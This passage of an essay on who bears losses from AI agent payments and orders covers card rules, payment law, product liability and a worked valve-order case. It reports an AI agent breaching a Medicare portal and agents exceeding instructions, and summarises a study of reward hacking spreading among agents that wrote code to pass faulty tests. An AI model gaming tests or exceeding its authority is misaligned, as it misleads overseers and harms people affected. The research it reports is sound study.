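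Fraud is the easier case. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, explains that when an agent has properly identified itself and the network has issued it a token, the issuer generally bears the fraud risk, as with other authenticated payments. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), an agent's purchase counts by default as one made without the card present, for which the merchant bears the loss. The two accounts are compatible because the loss seems to move to the issuer only after a check, as it does with 3D Secure, the extra check for online purchases.

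Suresh works for Worldpay, a card processor that serves merchants, and wants a future rule that spares them undue burden. That interest doesn't undermine the main observation that the card networks have announced no liability shift for agent payments. A shopper who complains that an agent misunderstood is raising a dispute, not reporting fraud, and the frameworks don't clearly cover such disputes. Merchants can often win when the customer just dislikes the goods, but they have to fight each case separately. They also face a new version of an old trick, in which a customer who is happy with the goods claims that the agent acted alone.

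American Express has gone furthest, promising in April 2026 to back cardholders' purchases by agents that have registered with it. This is easier for American Express than for Visa because it issues many of its own cards and often deals with the merchant directly too, much as Bank of America did in Fresno. But the promise is to the cardholder, and according to Suresh it doesn't settle what losses the merchant absorbs.

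EMVCo, the body that maintains the chip card standard, has set up a task force on agent payments and published a draft framework on September 1, 2026. The draft addresses a weakness of signed mandates. If a shopper lets her agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries and it places two $200 orders with different shops on the same day, each shop sees a valid mandate and an order within the limit, but neither can see that the total is $400. EMVCo (2026) proposes shared "Intent Services" where participants could register such an instruction, look it up and track how much of the limit the agent has used. An authorised bank could retrieve the same record in a dispute.

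Comments on the draft closed on September 30. The task force's chair, Clinton Allen, calls the draft a first step, and EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and to mark a payment as coming from one. EMVCo's announcement mentions no liability rule, and there is no reason to expect one. EMVCo also wrote the chip standard, but the card networks later decided who paid for counterfeit fraud.

The card networks are still building their tools for agent payments. In Visa's Agentic Ready programme, issuers are testing these payments with live cards and real shops. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have both released products for managing agent risk and are working with the payments company Ant International on a common way of identifying agents. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*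 (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is passing to whoever decides what the software may do. If that is right, Levitin's complaint about chip cards could return, because merchants would again be accepting terms they had little part in writing.

### Is the law missing, or the proof?

The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, a payments industry group, concludes in *Agentic Payments: An Industry Approach to Liability and Authority* (May 2026) that existing payments law is a workable foundation, and it wants industry groups to fill the gaps. The paper borrows three questions from the law on human agents: does the agent really act for this person, how far does its authority go, and who is responsible if something goes wrong? FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), the announcement of a webinar held with Meta, openly states one motive, to get ahead of "fragmented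 or rigid regulatory intervention".

GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, similarly considers the law able to allocate liability but thinks practical proof that somebody delegated the authority is missing. GLEIF's business is identity, so one would expect it to notice this gap. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), however, reports in its write-up of a June roundtable that there is generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

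Courts can decide almost any dispute between a shopper and a merchant under existing law. But they would decide each dispute separately, the evidence may not exist, and the sums involved are rarely large enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

Public authorities have so far mostly described the problem. An IMF note divides an agent payment into forming the intention, authorising the payment, and settling it, and treats the legal and liability questions as unresolved. Older payment rules fit badly partly because they start at authorisation, while the agent that misread the headphone listing went wrong earlier, when forming the intention. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from AI agents as of April 2026, but that judgement concerned the stability of the financial system and doesn't settle who pays for a single bad purchase.

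### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

In *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), the customer won because he had not knowingly given a thief his code. Somebody who connects a debit card to a shopping agent has knowingly given it the means to pay. Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, treats this like lending a card to a relative. If the relative spends more than agreed, the customer is liable for all of it until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card.

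Lawyers expect the same result for software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent credentials, even if the agent exceeded what the consumer intended. So if the shopper's agent spends $1,900 instead of $200 from her bank account, she could owe the whole $1,900, because the $50 limit covers only unauthorised transfers. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, traces the problem to a definition under which a payment is either authorised or not, with no category for payments by an agent that exceeded its authority.

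A credit card gives her a better chance of getting her money back. Authorization there depends on whether the person who made the purchase had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that strays too. But the credit card rules also let a customer dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If she succeeds, the issuer can try to recover the money from the merchant. The shopper may therefore bear the loss if she linked a debit card, while the merchant may bear it for the same mistake if she linked a credit card.

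Firms have neither protection. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists law for agent payments that is familiar from older disputes: agency law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), Article 4A for wire transfers, and the card networks' rules. If a company lets an agent send wires and a forged email leads the agent to pay a fake supplier, Article 4A would most likely treat the company like an employer whose employee was fooled in the same way. The order would count as authorised, and the company would bear the loss.

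The law on contracts for goods is a little less settled. Suppose the hardware chain allows its agent to order up to 200 heaters, but the agent misjudges a cold forecast and orders 1,000 at $40 each. The 800 extra heaters cost $32,000. Under UETA, the order is the chain's own act. UETA's rules on errors are unlikely to help the chain, because they cover messages that change or go wrong in transmission, and the order arrived exactly as the agent wrote it.

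Agency law offers a second route to the same result. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a human buyer who exceeds a private limit still binds the employer if the employer made it look as though the buyer had full authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, does not regard a computer program as an agent in the legal sense, but a court could borrow the doctrine. In that case, if the chain's agent had shown the manufacturer a mandate limited to 200 heaters, the manufacturer could hardly claim to have been misled. If the manufacturer saw only a valid pass to place orders, the chain would probably have to pay.

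The chain could then turn to the company that supplied the agent. An employee who exceeds instructions may in principle have to compensate the employer, but software has no money, so any claim has to rest on the supplier's contract. If that contract caps liability at a year's fees of $6,000, the chain still bears $26,000. A cap does not always settle how much the supplier owes, though. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta had one, and a Georgia judge still let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence.

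Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, considers it settled that an agent's acts are attributed to its deployer, and thinks the law leaves open only questions of evidence. Anthropic, however, warned investors in its securities filing that it is unclear when an agent's acts bind the firm that deploys it. Both can be right about different cases. It is fairly clear that an order counts as the deployer's if the agent was working as the deployer had set it up. It is much less clear when an outsider has tricked the agent, or when agents from several firms each contributed a step and none of them placed the order on its own.

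Firms that blame their software have had little success in court. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Software suppliers can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

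### An outsider's loss

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nothing described so far in this section determines who pays for that breach. There was no purchase to charge back, no mandate, no order to attribute to a buyer, and no payment to reverse under Article 4A. American Express's promise would not have applied either, since it protects cardholders who chose to use an agent.

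After such a breach, whoever runs the system has to pay to investigate, close the hole and notify the people whose records were exposed. Those people bear any harm that follows. The agent's developer covers these losses only if somebody brings a claim or the developer offers to pay. Website owners are in a similar position when a distant network diverts their traffic, except that here the responsible company is known and has money.

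In Australia a claim would probably rest on negligence, and the likely defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defence is weakening. The general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, and they argue that published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and did something irreversible have made that kind of harm foreseeable. They may be right, but a claimant also has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and courts are cautious about finding one when the loss is purely financial.

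Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault. The statute otherwise leaves the claimant's task much as it was. For example, an issuer that lost to a grocer under the economic loss rule would lose again if the grocer had used an AI agent.

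California also went to court itself, suing OpenAI on November 16, 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including one in July that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case may establish how much care a developer owes the public, but the firms whose systems the agents entered may not recover their costs from it. Any penalties may go to the government, as they did when Optus and T-Mobile were penalized for failed emergency calls.

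The EU has extended its law on defective products to software, including AI, through a revised Product Liability Directive that applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume the defect or the link, as long as the victim shows that it is likely. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it was defective, so a manufacturer cannot easily avoid liability by showing that the agent learned the harmful behavior later.

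The directive is strong where it applies, but it does not cover most of the losses that agents cause between firms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use only for work, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. They cannot claim for purely financial loss. Neither the shopper with the wrong headphones nor the hardware chain with 800 spare heaters has a claim under the directive.

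The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not have done much for the Medicare portal either, had it been in Europe. A public agency cannot claim under the directive. Exposing a record does not destroy or corrupt it, so a patient would have to show a recognised psychological injury. Manufacturers are also not liable for products they never placed on the market or put into service, which might excuse a developer whose agent escaped during a test.

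In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for other claims, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European firm that loses money because of a stranger's agent therefore has to rely on the negligence law of whichever country's courts hear the case, as a Dutch shop does when a foreign carrier passes on a false route.

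## Which of the older rules could work for AI agents?

A firm that loses money because of a stranger's AI agent can sue for negligence, but most of the older networks adopted rules that were cheaper to use than a lawsuit. A hypothetical order between three firms shows how those rules might divide such a loss.

Firm A makes water pumps and needs 1,000 valves within a week. Its agent asks a broker agent, run by firm C, to find them. Firm B sells suitable valves in packs of ten, at $5 per valve. C's agent takes 1,000 to be the number of packs and orders 10,000 valves from B's agent, which accepts. B makes the valves to order and delivers them all together, two weeks after A needed them. A's production line stops, which costs A $400,000. A has no use for 9,000 of the valves, and other buyers will pay only $3 each for them. Whoever ends up with them loses $2 on each, or $18,000 in total.

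### Who would pay

Under ordinary law, A would probably have to take all the valves, since C was acting for A. A could then claim from C as far as C's terms of service allow. The older rules give a range of answers, some only by analogy.

| Rule | Who bears the $18,000 | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trading partner agreement | A, or B if B made A use C | A contract between A and B before the order |
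| Article 4A | C | A statute, and records showing where the number changed |
| Chargeback | Probably A, or B if A's original instruction counts as proof | A shared network, a category for this mistake, and an operator that can take money back |
| Liability shift | Whichever firm skipped an agreed safeguard | A safeguard, a record of who used it, and an operator |
| Entry-point warranty | C | A rulebook, and an entry point that is known and solvent |
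| No rule, as in internet routing | A if it has paid, B if it has not | Nothing |

Article 4A covers payments, but section 4A-303 deals with this same mistake. A bank that is told to send $1,000 and sends $10,000 can charge its customer only $1,000, and has to recover the rest from the recipient, if it can. If the same rule applied to valves, C would have to pay for the 9,000 that A never asked for.

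A chargeback would work less well, because B could dispute it by showing a genuine order for 10,000 valves, and the card networks have no category for an agent that misread its instructions.

To apply a liability shift, a network could require every order to carry the buyer's signed instruction and require sellers to check the order against it. C would pay if it had dropped the instruction, B if it had ignored a mismatch, and A if it had never signed an instruction.

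Under a warranty like the automated clearing house's, C would be in the position of the gym's bank. Because C put the order into B's system, it would guarantee that A had authorised the order. A authorised only 1,000 valves, so C would owe B the $18,000 however careful C had been.

Under all of these rules, A bears the $400,000 loss unless another firm has promised in writing to cover it. That seems right in this case. Holding 1,000 spare valves would tie up $5,000, which costs $400 a year at 8% interest. The stock is worth holding if the chance of a stoppage is more than 0.1% a year, and only A knows how much its production line depends on valves.

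C can prevent the mistake by asking whether A means packs or single valves, which might cost a cent per order. If C's agent misreads one order in 10,000, paying for the direct loss costs C an average of $1.80 per order, which is ample reason to ask. Making C pay for stopped production lines as well would raise the average to $41.80, and C would have to pass that on even to customers who have no production line. So Article 4A and the entry-point warranty give the most sensible result here, in which C bears the direct loss and A bears the rest.

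### What agent systems have and lack

Most of the rules in the table bind firms because they joined or signed something. When an agent pays by card, the card network's rulebook covers the payment, but a firm can use the Agent2Agent protocol without joining anything. In the valve case, C is the closest thing to an operator, because A and B both have accounts with it. A big broker could write a loss rule into the terms for both sides, but an operator that is likely to be sued may write terms that protect itself, as ARIN did with its indemnity.

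B can collect from C only if C is a real company that B can find. Signed agent cards help with that, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the model searches for that text on its own systems. Simple markers worked almost perfectly on agents whose owners were not trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the paper uses markers carried by the meaning of a passage, which survive paraphrasing. The method presumably fails if the owner runs a downloaded model on their own machines, because no supplier can then do the search.

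Records are the next problem. A's log shows 1,000 and B's shows 10,000, and only C's can show how the number changed. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how courts should handle harm done by people and AI systems together, argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. On that view, a court could hold a missing log against C, which would give every broker a reason to keep one. The British judge in Alain Job's cash machine case, however, did not hold the missing records against the bank.

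AI agents most lack a test for error as simple as checking for a gap in SWIFT's message numbers. An order for 10,000 valves looks the same whether or not it is a mistake. The only way to tell is to compare it with what A wanted, which someone has to write down in a form B's agent can read. Google's payment mandates record a shopper's price limit in this way. If A's staff told their agent only to keep the factory supplied, B's agent has nothing specific to compare the order with.

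Finally, somebody has to be able to collect. Visa can take money from an acquirer, but nobody has that power over C, and an $18,000 claim is barely worth suing over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that infrastructure for agents is less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders often cannot trace a harm to a design choice, partly because companies do not publish all they know about their risk management.

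### Where agents differ from older networks

The checks used in electronic data interchange detect changes to a message in transit. In the valve case, C's agent wrote a new order, and any control total in it would be 10,000 and would match. Every technical check would pass because the mistake was about what "1,000" meant.

Agents can also notice likely mistakes that older programs could not. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the law professor Margaret Radin's remark in 2000 that computers do not know "when you meant 100 even though you typed 1000", and adds that language models call this into question. B's agent could quite easily notice that 10,000 valves is an unusually large first order for a small pump maker. Jonathan Mance's test in *Quoine*, based on what an honest and reasonable trader would have recognised, is therefore easier to apply to an agent than to a pricing program.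 But if B is liable only for what its agent actually noticed, B has a reason to deploy one that does not check for mistakes, just as the *Studco* ruling gave banks a reason not to read their warnings.

Trading partners in the 1990s usually knew each other before they exchanged an order, but A's agent may have only just met C's. This weakens the entry-point warranty, because a broker that accepts any agent has not chosen its customers as the gym's bank did. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues that open networks of agents need registration and vetting because a model's error becomes a mistaken transaction, which can then pass down a chain of services that trust each other.

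Many agents run on the same few models, which affects both prevention and insurance. Agents that share a model may be less likely to catch each other's mistakes. If C's agent misreads one order in 10,000 and B's agent catches nine mistakes in ten, one bad order in 100,000 gets through. But if B's agent runs on the same model and misreads packs in the same way, it may catch none of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on groups of agents, lists shared models as an advantage because copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes.

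The last difference concerns outsiders, whom the older networks also handled worst. If A's pumps were meant for a farm that then lost its crop, no rule in the table would compensate the farmer.

### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can pick up bad habits from each other, whereas Swiss Bank's loss of a telex did not lead other banks to lose theirs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models.

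Each agent got a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everybody's work, which labelled code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence telling them that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of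 those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted.

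Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Within three rounds, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Where honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating does not always last.

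The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The agents were teammates, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens between firms that trade with each other.

If it does, fault becomes harder to place. Suppose C's agent pads its orders because it has seen a marketplace accept padded orders from other brokers' agents. C would blame the marketplace, which would blame whoever deployed the first agent to pad orders. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame through AI systems, predicts that some such harms can't be traced to any one person's choices. It suggests looking at the platform's operator, because letting agents mix without supervision is itself a decision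 about safety. Vaid's findings support that, since the "accepted" label had a large effect and the operator controls what its checks accept.

### Proposals for agents

Kolt warns that basing a firm's liability on how much control it has over its agent, as the law on human agents suggests, would reward firms for controlling their software less. Kolt would instead consider how well each firm could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to repair it. In the valve case, these two criteria can point to different firms. C could have prevented the mistake with one question, but may be a start-up with almost no money. The developer of its model might have billions but be unable to see C's orders. If resources count for more than prevention, the developer ends up insuring every bad order its customers' agents place.

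Kolt would also extend liability to carelessness in designing, choosing or supervising an agent, which could make A liable if it had picked an unreliable broker. But such liability usually covers only foreseeable harm, a limit that may not suit software whose behaviour is so hard to predict. And if courts expect more care from specialised agents than from general ones, as they do from human specialists, the richest developers might leave building them to less careful companies.

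Strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, avoids some of these questions. *Acting with AI* cites the legal scholar David Vladeck's view that it may be the only stable rule for advanced systems. The paper would reserve strict liability mainly for defects in AI systems that work as simple tools, but it concedes that a purely strict rule compensates victims better when the evidence really is unavailable.

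A strict rule also settles in advance who takes on the software's share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses a case in which the AI system is 15% at fault, the victim 10%, the deployer 40% and the user 35%. The software cannot pay, so its 15% has to go to someone else. If the deployer takes all of it, the deployer's share rises to 55%. If some of it goes to the victim, the victim gets less compensation.

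Other proposals concentrate on evidence and repair. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that would link agents to legal identities, certify their properties, collect incident reports and undo their actions. Undoing actions would help A most, because C could cancel the order before B started work. Chan and colleagues point out two problems. Sellers will find it hard to predict demand if buyers can reverse orders freely, and users will watch their agents less if somebody else pays for the mistakes. They suggest premiums and deductibles for the second problem, so A would still lose, say, the first $2,000.

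Certification has a poor precedent. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites carrying a well-known privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. They also accept that knowing who is behind an agent does not settle who should pay. Vaid's results raise a concern about shared logs and incident reports, because records that help investigators may also teach agents how to cheat. Giving auditors but not agents access to these records would be safer, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

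Tomašev and colleagues propose holding a group of agents legally responsible as a group, somewhat like a firm, because it is so hard to trace fault among many agents. The farmer could then claim from the group without proving which agent went wrong, but this would not settle how to divide the $18,000 among A, B and C, who are all in the group. Unlike a company, three agents that worked together for one afternoon also have no assets or registered address. The firms behind them would have to answer the claim in their place, and B could then owe the farmer for C's mistake.

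The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry scheme proposed by Blycha and colleagues, is designed to stop the order before it causes a loss to divide. A would register its agent with a machine-readable mandate, and software would check each act against the mandate beforehand. If the mandate allowed at most 2,000 valves, the software would block the order or send it to a person. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that badly drafted terms can do more harm than good, and that in most transactions the system compares the two sides' records only afterwards. Ordinary law would still govern harm to outsiders, and the benefit depends on how many firms register. A supercomputer simulation is testing whether the scheme reduces harm, but there are no results yet. The scheme also relies on A to set a sensible limit, and a limit of 12,000 would have let this order through.

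Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would solve the problem of C having no money to pay damages. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents at all unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Chan and colleagues think that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices.

The difficulty is again that so many agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an $18,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, totalling $180,000. If the mistakes are unrelated, a year with more than 20 claims will be very rare. If instead one faulty model update causes the same mistake at all 1,000 firms once a century, the average is still $180,000 a year, but the insurer owes $18 million in a single year. It would have to charge much more for that risk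 or exclude it, which would leave firms without cover when they most needed it.

### Early rules or late ones?

A rule written in 2026 would rest on very little experience and could be hard to undo. Article 4A's rule on paying by account number alone is out of date but still in force. Technical choices can be just as hard to undo, and Chan and colleagues give the internet's routing protocol as an example. They also think large companies could shut out rivals by refusing to recognise their agents' IDs. A compulsory registry or insurance policy would cost a three-person broker proportionally more than Google.

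Waiting also causes losses. Suppose C handles a million orders a year and misreads one in 10,000. Those 100 mistakes cause $1.8 million in direct losses, which C could prevent by spending $10,000 on questions. Until somebody can make C pay, A and firms like it bear those losses, though they cannot see how C's agent reads an order. Uncertainty also keeps agents out of useful work. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. They quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said there was no agreed standard for verifying an agent or for deciding who is liable.

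The sizes of the two risks depend on the kind of rule. If an early rule wrongly made B do the checking, at five cents an order, it would cost $40,000 a year more than making C do it, but it would still prevent most of the $1.8 million loss. Naming the wrong payer is a fairly cheap mistake as long as that party can check orders and afford to pay. Prescribing a particular safeguard is riskier, because the safeguard may be out of date in two years and its owners will want to keep it. These figures are invented, and no one has published a reliable rate for agents' ordering mistakes, so the case for moving early depends on such mistakes being reasonably common.

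A rule can also take effect on a date announced well in advance. The card networks gave four years' notice of their chip rule, but that was too short for merchants whose new terminals were still waiting for certification.
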